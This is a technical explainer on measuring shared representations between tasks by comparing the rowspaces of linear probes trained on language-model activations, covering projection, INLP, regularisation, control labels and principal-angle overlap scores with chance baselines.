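# Measuring shared representations between tasks with the rowspaces of probes

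## What a probe's rowspace is and what it measures

A linear probe is a simple model that predicts a label from a neural network's internal activity. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network represents at a given stage of its computation, such as whether a word is a noun or whether the answer the network is about to give is correct. A probe multiplies the network's activity by a matrix of weights. The rows of this matrix span a small subspace, called the probe's rowspace, and changes in activity orthogonal to it don't affect the prediction. Researchers can therefore train probes for two tasks on the same network and compare their rowspaces to investigate whether the network represents both tasks in the same way.

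### Activations and probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text, it computes a list of d numbers, called the activation h, which later layers build on. The length d is 768 in BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, and 3,584 in the more recent Qwen 2.5 7B. The activation is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space, and different inputs give different points.

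To train a probe, a researcher runs many labelled inputs through the network, records one activation for each, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. The network itself stays unchanged. This prediction problem is the probe's task. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) describes a probe as a classifier that extracts a property of interest directly from a representation, and credits the idea to papers from 2016 and 2017 by Adi and colleagues and by Alain and Bengio.

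The weights of a linear probe form a matrix W with one row per output. Each row has the same length as h, and its output is its dot product with h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A probe with a single row w gives one score, w·h, and predicts "yes" when the score passes a threshold. A probe with k rows gives k scores, the vector Wh, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most probes also add a constant to each score, but this constant is the same for every activation, so it doesn't affect which directions the probe measures.

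### Rowspace, nullspace and projection

The rowspace of W is the set of all weighted sums of its rows. A single nonzero row spans a line through the origin, two rows that aren't multiples of each other span a plane, and k rows span at most k dimensions. The nullspace is the set of all vectors x for which Wx = 0. These vectors have a dot product of zero with every row, so they are perpendicular to the whole rowspace. In practice, the nullspace is much larger than the rowspace. For activations of length 3,584, a probe with four outputs has a rowspace of at most four dimensions and a nullspace of at least 3,580.

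Every activation splits in exactly one way into a part that lies in the rowspace and a part that lies in the nullspace. Projection onto the rowspace keeps the one and discards the other. If P is the matrix that carries out this projection, then h = Ph + (h − Ph), and multiplying by W gives

Wh = WPh + W(h − Ph) = WPh,

because h − Ph lies in the nullspace and W sends it to zero. The probe's output is the same whether it receives the full activation or only the projection.

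For example, let a probe's single row be w = (3, 4, 0) and let the activation be h = (2, 1, 5). The score is w·h = 3·2 + 4·1 + 0·5 = 10. The projection of h onto the rowspace is Ph = ((w·h)/(w·w))w = (10/25)w = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and its score is also 3.6 + 6.4 = 10. The remainder, h − Ph = (0.8, −0.6, 5), has a score of 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0. The remainder is much longer than Ph, so most of this activation has no effect on the score. Changing the 5 in h to −300 would still give a score of 10.

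*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) zeroes the components of a vector that lie along a classifier's rowspace. The classifier uses only those components, so this removes everything it relied on, but a new classifier may still find information in the components that remain.

A probe that picks the highest of K class scores reads at most K − 1 directions of the activation, because its choice depends only on the differences between scores. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves this and gives the example of a probe that distinguishes 11 positions in a text. That probe reads at most ten directions of an activation with 1,024 or more dimensions.

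The rowspace also omits some of the information in a probe's weights. The vectors w, 5w and −w have the same rowspace because they lie on one line, although −w gives the opposite answer to w. A probe for "this answer is correct" and a probe for "this answer is wrong" can therefore have identical rowspaces. The rowspace shows which subspace of the representation a probe reads, but not how the probe turns what it reads into an answer, so comparing rowspaces alone misses differences in that second step.

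Whether those directions reflect something about the network, and not just one trained probe, depends on the data. *FiberTune* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models that control robots, describes a favourable case. Suppose the target y depends linearly on the activation h, so that y = Jh + noise, where the noise averages zero whatever h is, and both y and h have mean zero. The least-squares probe is then the average of yhᵀ times the inverse of the average of hhᵀ. Since the average of yhᵀ equals J times the average of hhᵀ, the probe is J, and its rowspace is exactly the set of directions on which the target depends. This result requires unlimited data, activations that vary in every direction, and a target that really does follow the linear model. For a label like "correct answer", nobody knows in advance whether the linear model is true.

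### Why compare two tasks

Much of the interest in probe directions comes from the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form, given in Vauban's *Linear Representation Hypothesis* (a page of software documentation), the hypothesis is that a high-level concept such as sentiment or truthfulness corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the dot product of an activation with that direction gives the strength of the concept. The hypothesis is contested as a general account of networks, but where it holds, there is a specific direction for a probe to find.

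One probe might predict whether a model's answers to arithmetic problems are correct, and another might do the same for trivia questions. If the model has a single internal signal for correctness, both probes can detect it and we would expect their rowspaces to lie close together, but if it has a separate signal for each kind of question, the rowspaces may have little in common. This matters in practice because someone monitoring a model for errors would much rather train one probe than a new one for every subject. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) compared correctness probes on seven data sets and found that most pairs pointed in quite different directions.

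*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) compared probes for nine language tasks throughout the training of BERT models to see when the tasks began to share information and when they became more distinct. One advantage of comparing probes was that the tasks could use different texts, so the same sentences didn't have to be annotated for all nine. *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compared the directions that separate right from wrong answers in 50 models. Within one benchmark, the similarity score reached 0.87 even between unrelated models, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Across benchmarks, the directions were nearly perpendicular.

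Probes that look unrelated may also share parts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports probes for different positions in a sequence that were built by formula instead of trained. They all used the same set of vectors for the items that could fill a position, and they largely matched the accuracy of trained probes.

### Decodable, overlapping, used

It is easy to conclude more from comparisons like these than they support. The weakest claim is that a label is decodable, meaning that some probe predicts it well from the activations. A second is that two probes rely on overlapping directions. The strongest is that the network uses one concept for both tasks, so that a single internal variable affects its behaviour in each.

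A probe's success at decoding information from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that information. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) trained probes to detect whether a word lies inside a relative clause, such as "the officers love" in "the skater the officers love is happy". A model needs this information to choose between "is" and "are". Every layer of the BERT models encoded the boundary of the clause. But when they altered the part of the activation that encoded it and ran the rest of the model, only changes in the middle layers affected the choice of verb in the way English grammar predicts.

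Multiple-choice questions show a similar gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model chose the right option 56.7% of the time, while a linear probe on its activations reached 76.3%.

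Overlap also doesn't establish that two tasks share a concept, since they may share only a way of writing the answer. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a subspace in a late layer of Qwen3-8B that preserved performance on judging syllogisms. The same subspace mattered for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only when the MMLU answers were "1" and "2", as they were in the syllogism task, and not when they were letters.

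### Where the idea came from

The practice grew out of work on word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues extracted the main directions from difference vectors such as "he" minus "she" and treated the result as a "gender subspace". In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the hand-picked word pairs with trained classifiers, removing each classifier's rowspace before training the next. They concluded that gender in these embeddings occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. The 2021 study of relative clauses reversed the rowspace part of the activation instead of deleting it, as the earlier work had done. Comparing tasks or concepts is now common enough to have its own controls. For example, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), on arithmetic in language models, compares the angle between two probes' subspaces with the angles in 1,000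 random pairs.

### Two readings of "rowspace information"

The phrase "rowspace information" has no standard technical definition. Some papers use similar terms. For example, *FiberTune* uses "probe row space" for the directions that predict an action. "Rowspace information" could reasonably mean either of two quantities.

One measure is geometric and uses only the probes' weights to calculate how closely two rowspaces coincide. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) computes such a score for subspaces tied to different model behaviours, from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones, and offers it as a measure of "shared representation". Müller-Eberstein and colleagues go further and equate comparing two probes' subspaces with measuring the information relevant to both tasks, even though they calculate the angles between trained probes without using labels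 or activations. "Rowspace overlap" is a safer name for this quantity.

The other reading is predictive, and the word "information" suits it better. It measures how well a classifier can predict task B's labels from activations projected onto the rowspace of task A's probe. The test adapts a definition from Hernandez and Andreas (2021), *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, in which a subspace encodes a task if the best probe on the projected activations is as accurate as the best probe on the full activations, within a tolerance of 0.05. By this standard, a six-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768-dimensional activations was enough to encode parts of speech at the fourth layer, where accuracy was 88%. A control task that gave each word an arbitrary label needed 128 dimensions.

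"Information" here means information that a particular type of classifier can extract, so a measurement of rowspace information means little unless the type of classifier is also reported. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* illustrates this with large prime numbers. One can quickly write out the digits of a prime given in the form 2ᵏ − 1, but finding "the next prime after that one" requires testing integer after integer, even though both descriptions identify a single number. Similarly, what a probe can recover from a representation depends on the type of probe. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed the gender directions from their word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network was still 85% accurate.

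Two probes can have zero overlap even when the rowspace of one contains all the information that the other uses. For example, task A's probe is again w = (3, 4, 0), and task B's probe is v = (0, 0, 1). The two are perpendicular, so their overlap is zero. But if the third number in the data is always half of task A's score, as it is for h = (2, 1, 5), where the score is 10, then a classifier restricted to task B's rowspace can predict task A's labels exactly as well as w does.

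The effect is milder in real models. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) stacked the probes for eight concepts into one matrix and measured what fraction of another probe's direction lay in its rowspace. For a probe that detects privacy violations, the fraction was 0.014. They then transferred that probe to a second model using only the directions that the eight probes read. It scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.95 when they used the whole activation. Most of the signal was lost, as the small overlap suggests, but not all of it. Lee and Kondor attribute such remaining signal to correlations between the concepts.

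Park and colleagues found a larger difference between a probe for the correct option and a probe for the option the model later chooses. In later layers, the average angle between the two probes' subspaces approached 90 degrees, about the same as for random subspaces. However, the activations projected onto each subspace still had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.8, compared with 0.2 or less for random subspaces. This similarity score uses activations but no labels, so it is somewhere between the two readings.

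A change of coordinates can also change the angle between two probes' rowspaces without changing how well each probe's scores predict the other task's labels. As Lee and Kondor point out, two networks can produce identical outputs from hidden activations that differ by an invertible linear map, and a probe's weights can be adjusted to keep its scores the same. In the toy example, suppose we replace the third number of every activation with the sum of the third and the first. Task A's probe is still (3, 4, 0) and task B's becomes (−1, 0, 1). Both give every input the same score as before, so each predicts the other task's labels equally well, but the angle between their rowspaces falls from 90 degrees to about 65.

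## Training the probes and extracting their rowspaces

### Choosing activations and splitting the data

The angle between two rowspaces depends on the coordinates of the activations, so both probes need to be trained on activations from the same layer of the same network. The activations should also come from the same position in the text, or at least from positions that play the same role, such as the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the question. Park and colleagues, for example, trained their probes for the correct option and for the model's own choice on the same activations, taken just before the model answers.

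The choice of token position can matter. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured how closely sentiment directions from two separate samples of text agree. In English, agreement was higher in all four models when they used the last token's activation instead of the average over all tokens. They chose the layer using ten topics and measured agreement on fifteen others. Without a split like this, a researcher who tries dozens of layers and reports the highest overlap will overstate the true overlap.

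The test data also has to be independent of the training data, and a random split doesn't guarantee this when many activations come from the same text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the activations that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B produce while reasoning step by step. They copied each activation into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled the activation by whether that answer was correct. They then trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 tasks. Each question supplied around 200 strongly correlated activations, so they split the data by question and tested each probe only on questions it hadn't seen. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also groups its data by question and uses held-out scores to choose the layer and the number of dimensions.

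### Regularisation

When an activation has more coordinates than there are training examples, many weight vectors can separate the training data perfectly. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes a probe with 2,049 parameters and 64 training examples. Such a probe may classify new examples well, but its direction could still be noisy, and that noise matters much more when comparing rowspaces than when measuring accuracy.

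The usual remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the weights to the training loss. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight penalty strengths between 0.0001 and 1,000 and chose among them by cross-validation within the training questions, so the test questions did not influence the choice.

The penalty changes the direction of the weights as well as their length. This is easiest to see for a least-squares probe with two classes. Let C be the covariance matrix of the activations, Δ the difference between the two class averages, and α the penalty strength. The weights are then

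w = c(C + αI)⁻¹Δ,

where c is a constant and I is the identity matrix. With a very large α, w points along Δ. With a small α, the inverse of C shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot and enlarges those in which they vary little. Two tasks with the same C and Δ can therefore produce different rowspaces if one probe has a much stronger penalty. It's worth repeating the comparison at several penalty strengths to see whether the overlap depends on them.

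### Control labels

A probe can also succeed by memorising something incidental, such as the label for each word. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained a second probe to predict these control labels. On representations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. The paper calls the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real labels but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

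The control should test for whatever shortcut the probe could use. In the step-by-step reasoning data, activations from earlier positions led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. The control probes averaged 0.55 for LLaMA and 0.53 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the real probes, so position explains little of the real probes' success.

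*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that selectivity assumes the representation contains nothing that helps to predict the random labels. But random labels that depend on the word are easy to predict from any representation that identifies the word. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 12 linguistic properties at 19 points in the training of two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. For two of the properties, which describe a word's place in the grammatical structure of a sentence, selectivity was negative throughout. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how easily word identity can be read from the activations, so a negative score doesn't mean that the property is absent.

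Control probes also help interpret the rowspace comparison. If the rowspaces of the control probes for tasks A and B overlap as much as those of the real probes, the overlap may come from word identity or position rather than anything specific to the tasks.

### Returning to the original coordinates

Researchers often standardise activations before training a probe, by subtracting each coordinate's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. The penalty then treats all coordinates alike, and a few with large values can't dominate. However, the resulting weights apply to the standardised activations. Since

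w·((h − μ)/σ) = (w/σ)·h − constant,

where the divisions are coordinate by coordinate, the equivalent weights for the original activations are w/σ. For a probe with several outputs, this means dividing each column of W by the standard deviation of its coordinate.

If the two tasks use different texts, their data will usually have different standard deviations, and comparing standardised weights without converting them back to the original coordinates can make unrelated directions look identical. Suppose both probes have standardised weights (1, 1), but the standard deviations are (1, 10) in task A's data and (10, 1) in task B's. The weights in the original coordinates are (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), which are about 79 degrees apart.

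Subtracting the mean activation should not change a probe's rowspace, because the probe's constant can absorb the shift. Wang and colleagues found an exception when training stops early. One of their probes predicted the logarithm of a word's frequency, which averaged −6.93, but the optimiser could move the constant by only about 1.5 in the available steps. When they didn't centre the activations, the weights made up the shortfall by growing along the average activation. The rowspaces of two such probes could overlap simply because both contain that direction. Centring both the activations and the target values prevents this.

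### Centring the rows of a softmax probe

A softmax probe has one row per class and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes, where zᵢ is the score of class i. If we add the same vector v to every row, every score increases by v·h. This multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(v·h), so the probabilities don't change, although the rowspace can change a great deal.

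A two-class probe might have rows (1, 5) and (0, 5). These rows aren't multiples of each other, so they span the whole plane. But for an activation h = (h₁, h₂), the scores are h₁ + 5h₂ and 5h₂. The 5h₂ terms cancel in their difference, h₁, so only the direction (1, 0) affects the decision.

We remove this common part by subtracting the average row, (0.5, 5), from each row. This leaves (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), which span only the line through (1, 0). In general, the centred rows add up to zero, so for a probe with K classes they span at most K − 1 directions, the limit mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues centre the rows of all their classification probes. Probes that make a separate yes-or-no decision for each output don't need this step, because each score is used on its own.

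Some training methods centre the rows automatically. With an L2 penalty on all rows, the best solution has an average row of zero, since any part common to all rows would add to the penalty without improving the predictions. Without a penalty, ordinary gradient descent never changes the average row, so any common part in the random initial weights remains after training. If two probes with the same number of classes start from the same random weights, their uncentred rowspaces both contain this average row, even if the tasks have nothing in common.

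### Choosing the number of dimensions

A centred probe for 16 classes can have a rowspace of 15 dimensions, but some of them may hardly affect its predictions. The singular value decomposition of W gives perpendicular directions that span the rowspace. Each direction has a singular value, which is how far the vector of scores moves when an activation moves one unit along that direction. We can therefore keep only the k directions with the largest singular values. We have to do this after converting W to the original coordinates, because rescaling the columns changes both the directions and their order. Singular values don't reflect how much the activations vary along each direction, so it is safer to also check the shortened probe's accuracy on held-out data when choosing k.

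Wang and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to the number of directions. Their measure, Concept Energy, uses the gradient of the model's training loss, which shows how small changes to an activation would affect the loss. They calculate the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the probe's rowspace and divide it by k/d, the average for a random subspace of the same dimension. They then take the base-2 logarithm and subtract the same quantity for a control probe. For parts of speech, the curves of Concept Energy over training with 4 directions had a median rank correlation of 0.93 with those for 15. With one direction, the correlation fell to 0.85, and by their calculation random noise was about 3.9 times as large as with 15.

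Another approach is to limit the rowspace's dimension during training. Hewitt and Liang wrote the weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, W = LR, where R has ℓ rows. Every row of W is then a weighted sum of the rows of R, so the rowspace has at most ℓ dimensions. With ℓ = 10, the linear probe for 45 parts of speech still scored 97.0%, and its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 33.0 points. Limiting the dimension reduced the probe's capacity to memorise words while barely reducing its accuracy on the real task.

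Hernandez and Andreas searched for the smallest subspace that encodes a task. They tried every dimension from 1 to 32, then 64, 128 and so on, and trained a new projection and classifier each time. Parts of speech and labels for grammatical relations needed at most ten dimensions in every layer they tested. However, their classifiers were small neural networks, so these subspaces aren't rowspaces of linear probes. Linear classifiers generally did slightly worse.

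The smallest sufficient subspace may also not be unique, because two directions can carry the same information, as in the earlier example of perpendicular probes.

### Iterative nullspace projection

The method that Ravfogel and colleagues used to remove gender from word embeddings is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It looks for all the directions from which a linear classifier can predict a label, and these directions form a subspace that we can compare between tasks. INLP works as follows:

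1. Train a linear classifier W₁ to predict the label from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of W₁.
3. Train a new classifier W₂ on the projected activations, with the same labels.
4. Project the original activations onto the intersection of the two nullspaces, which removes both rowspaces.
5. Continue until a new classifier can do no better than always guessing the most common label.

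The INLP subspace is the span of the rowspaces of W₁, W₂ and so on. With a binary label, each round adds one direction. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds for gender in word embeddings.

They prove that successive directions are perpendicular in the binary case if the loss is convex and each classifier is trained from zero weights by stochastic gradient descent. Each step adds a multiple of a training vector to the weights, and after the first round every training vector is perpendicular to w₁. Since w₂ starts at zero, it is a sum of multiples of these vectors, so it is also perpendicular to w₁.

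These conditions often fail in practice. If w₂ starts from random weights, it may have a component along w₁, and without a penalty nothing in training removes it. This component doesn't affect predictions, because the projected activations are zero in that direction, but it changes the angle between w₁ and w₂. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales each coordinate's step separately, so its steps aren't multiples of training vectors and the proof doesn't cover it. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid the lemma by adding up the projection matrices for all the rowspaces and finding the nullspace of the sum, which is the intersection of the individual nullspaces. A researcher who wants the INLP subspace can compute a perpendicular basis for the span of all the weight vectors.

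Later rounds may find directions that represent something other than the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to a set of biographies and listed the words closest to each of the first 15 gender directions. The first direction separated "he" and "his" from "she" and "her". The words at the male end of the fifth were years such as 1935 and 1955, and those at the female end of the eleventh included "preschool" and "caregivers". Some of these directions reflect social stereotypes, but Ravfogel and colleagues couldn't tell whether others reflected subtle differences in how people write about men and women or were noise.

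Two INLP subspaces could overlap in their later directions because of a shared writing style or subject, which is a problem for comparisons between tasks. It helps to report the overlap after each round and to use held-out data to decide when to stop. With few training examples, a classifier may still separate the training data long after it can no longer predict the labels of new examples.

### Weight vectors and class patterns

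The direction a probe reads may be quite different from the direction along which the classes differ. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, s + n and 0.1n, where s is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and n is noise unrelated to s. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference between them points along (1, 0). But the best probe is w = (1, −10), because its score is s + n − 10(0.1n) = s. Most of its weight is on the second coordinate, which contains no information about the label but lets the probe cancel the noise. The two directions are about 84 degrees apart.

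Suppose that in task B's data the second coordinate is noise unrelated to the first. The best probe for task B is then (1, 0). Both tasks have the same signal in the first coordinate, but their probes are nearly perpendicular because their noise differs.

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they drew maps of the brain from the weights of classifiers. In *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (2017), Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues attribute it to highly correlated inputs, weak signals and the large number of dimensions. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs to get the activation pattern a = Cw. In the example above, the covariance with the noise cancels and a points along (1, 0). This works because a least-squares probe without a penalty has weights w = cC⁻¹Δ, so Cw = cΔ, which points exactly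 along the class difference.

*Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, a study that decodes speech from brain activity, gives a formula for several outputs that also multiplies by the inverse covariance matrix of the outputs. This last step only mixes the patterns with one another and doesn't change the subspace they span, so a comparison of subspaces can leave it out.

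Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weight vector with the activation pattern in 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The activation pattern and the difference between class averages pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But the median cosine between the weight vector and the activation pattern was only 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. Random directions in spaces of this size usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the weight vector and the activation pattern are related but far from interchangeable.

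The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and recorded the cosine of the least similar pair. The median was 0.82 for LLaMA's weight vectors and 0.84 for Qwen's, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. Any two of these training sets share three quarters of their questions, so weights trained on separate data would probably be less similar.

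Whether to compare weights or patterns depends on the question. Rowspace information is about what a probe can read, so we should use the weights to measure it. In the example, projecting onto the pattern (1, 0) would leave s + n, which is noisier than the probe's own score. But if we want to know whether correct and wrong answers differ in the same way in two tasks, the patterns are more relevant. If the patterns agree but the weights don't, it is probably because the noise differs between the two data sets.

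A stable pattern may not be a direction that affects the model's answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction for each question from the averages of its successful and failed activations, then rotated the activation just before the answer towards that direction. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, but they had used the correct answer to each question to sort its activations. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

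### Comparing each probe with itself

Before comparing two tasks, we need to know how much each task's rowspace changes when we train the probe on different data. The simplest check is to split a task's training data in half, train a probe on each half and compare the two rowspaces. If these overlap by only 0.3, then an overlap of 0.3 between different tasks is no evidence that the network represents them differently.

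Said and colleagues found that this can be a serious problem even when probes predict well above chance. They split 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in each language into two halves, keeping all the messages on a topic in the same half, and took the difference between the class averages in each half as a direction. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, depending on the model, but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. In the least consistent case, a probe on the same layer still predicted sentiment with 62.5% accuracy (chance is 50%). The weights of logistic regression probes agreed even less between halves in all 23 combinations of model, language and method that they could test.

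Split-half scores can also be used to estimate how much agreement to expect between tasks. Because a split-half score r comes from directions fitted to only half the data, Said and colleagues first estimate the reliability of a direction fitted to all the data as g(r) = 2r/(1 + r). If two data sets share the same true direction and their errors are independent, the expected cosine is about √(g(r₁)g(r₂)). For example, if both tasks have a split-half score of 0.4, then g = 0.8/1.4 ≈ 0.57, and the expected cosine is also about 0.57 rather than 1. The measured cosine can exceed this value. It did in all 15 cases when Said and colleagues compared original texts with versions translated into English and back, probably because the two sets of texts shared their content and the estimated directions therefore shared some of their errors.

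High agreement between halves doesn't guarantee that the direction represents the right thing. In one Yoruba test, the most reproducible layer had a split-half score of 0.94, but its direction was almost identical (cosine 0.997) to the one that separated long sentences from short ones.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* uses a bootstrap instead of a split. It retrains each probe on 200 random resamples of its training pairs and calls a direction stable if the retrained probes' average cosine with the original is above 0.8. This makes better use of small data sets, but it is an easier test because every resample is drawn from the original probe's training data.

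In a split-half test of Concept Energy, Wang and colleagues divided the part-of-speech data for Pythia-410M into two sets of about 88,000 words with no sentences in common, and trained separate probes on each. The two Concept Energy curves had a median rank correlation of 0.93 across the model's 24 layers, and their first clear peak came at the same training step in 23 layers. This supports using the peaks to date when the model learns a concept. But they did not compare the angles between the rowspaces, and two different subspaces could produce similar curves.

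The amount of training data can also affect a geometric score. In one experiment, when the probes were trained on 1/64 of the data, their median accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, but the peak score before subtracting the control was about three times as high. After the subtraction, the peak score was close to its value with the full data. If one task has far more labelled examples than the other, it is therefore worth repeating the comparison with equal amounts of data.

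## Comparing two rowspaces by the angles between them

### From one angle to several

If two probes have a single row each, w and v, their rowspaces are lines, and we can compare them by the cosine of the angle between the lines:

cos θ = |w·v| / (‖w‖‖v‖),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. We take the absolute value because w and −w span the same line.

Comparing larger rowspaces takes several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in A's rowspace and a unit vector in B's rowspace. We then find the next closest pair among the vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and continue until the smaller rowspace has no directions left. Rowspaces of k_A and k_B dimensions therefore have min(k_A, k_B) principal angles.

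One matrix product gives all the principal angles. Let Q_A be a matrix whose k_A columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span A's rowspace, and let Q_B be the same for B. The singular value decomposition of each probe's centred weights provides such a basis. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B. Every unit vector in A's rowspace is Q_A a for some unit vector a, and every unit vector in B's is Q_B b for some unit vector b. Their dot product is aᵀ(Q_AᵀQ_B)b. Its largest possible value, which is the cosine of the smallest principal angle, is the largest singular value of Q_AᵀQ_B. Choosing a different basis only rotates a and b, so the result is the same.

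For example, let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the first three coordinate directions, and let A = span(e₁, e₂) and B = span(e₁, 0.6e₂ + 0.8e₃). The dot products between the basis vectors are

Q_AᵀQ_B = [1, 0; 0, 0.6],

so the cosines are 1 and 0.6, and the principal angles are 0 and about 53 degrees. The two planes share the direction e₁ and tilt away from each other in the remaining one.

### The overlap score

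A common way to summarise the angles is the mean squared cosine:

overlap(A, B) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²)/k, with k = min(k_A, k_B),

where σ₁ to σ_k are the singular values. In the example, the overlap is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. This is also the fraction of squared length that a vector from the smaller subspace keeps, on average, when we project it onto the larger one. Here e₁ keeps all of its squared length and 0.6e₂ + 0.8e₃ keeps 0.36 of it. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) uses this score to compare probes for different kinds of meaning in Llama 3 8B. Most of the subspaces were nearly disjoint, but those for spatial and ordinal relations overlapped.

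Different sets of principal angles can give the same average overlap. Two planes have an overlap of 0.5 if they share one direction and are perpendicular in the other, but also if both principal angles are 45 degrees and they share no direction. The overlap is 1 whenever the smaller rowspace lies inside the larger one, even if the larger one has fourteen more dimensions. It is therefore best to report all the angles and the dimensions of both rowspaces.

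*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* uses only the smallest angle, which is good for detecting a single shared direction but leaves out the other angles. Park and colleagues report the mean angle, which would be about 27 degrees for the planes above.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose B is a random subspace of d-dimensional space. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each is 1/d on average. Projecting the vector onto A keeps k_A of these coordinates (in a basis that includes A's directions), so on average it keeps k_A/d of the squared length. Adding this up over B's k_B basis vectors gives k_A k_B/d, and dividing by min(k_A, k_B) gives

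expected overlap = max(k_A, k_B)/d.

For two planes in four dimensions, this baseline is 0.5. In three dimensions it is 0.67, so the example's overlap of 0.68 would be about what we'd expect by chance. For two planes in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.0005. *Flag Varieties* (2026) reports a simulated random overlap of 0.0834 for subspaces the size of GPT-2's attention heads, which agrees with the formula's value of 64/768 = 0.0833.

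The formula only gives an average. We can find out how unusual an observed score is by drawing many random pairs of subspaces with the same dimensions and counting how many score at least as high. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* uses the fifth percentile of the smallest angle in its random pairs. Matching the dimensions matters because larger random subspaces are closer to each other.

### Why this baseline is weak

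The formula assumes that a probe's rowspace could point anywhere in activation space, but activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the vectors that individual layers of a Llama model add to the activation cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. The cosines between vectors from neighbouring layers, taken at different tokens, had a standard deviation of 0.033. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it would be 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero if we assume random directions, but less than two if we use the measured standard deviation.

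Trained probes often favour high-variance directions. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a direction trained to predict an "energy" score for texts captured between 1.6% and 4.8% of the variance in five representations, while random directions captured 0.05% to 0.26% on average. If two unrelated rowspaces both fall within the same m dimensions, their expected overlap is max(k_A, k_B)/m rather than max(k_A, k_B)/d. With m = 100 and d = 8,192, the expected overlap is about 80 times higher. An overlap far above the random baseline may therefore show only that both probes read high-variance directions.

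### Stronger baselines

One remedy is to use control probes again. We shuffle each task's labels, retrain both probes and measure their overlap, then repeat this a few hundred times. The activations, penalty and class sizes stay the same, so the control probes share most of the real probes' geometric biases.

*SteerCheck* (2026) uses a similar control for directions computed by averaging the differences between paired examples. It randomly flips the sign of each difference before averaging. The resulting directions can still partly align with the original one, which makes sense if every difference contains the concept, because random signs cancel it only approximately. Such a baseline can therefore include some real overlap.

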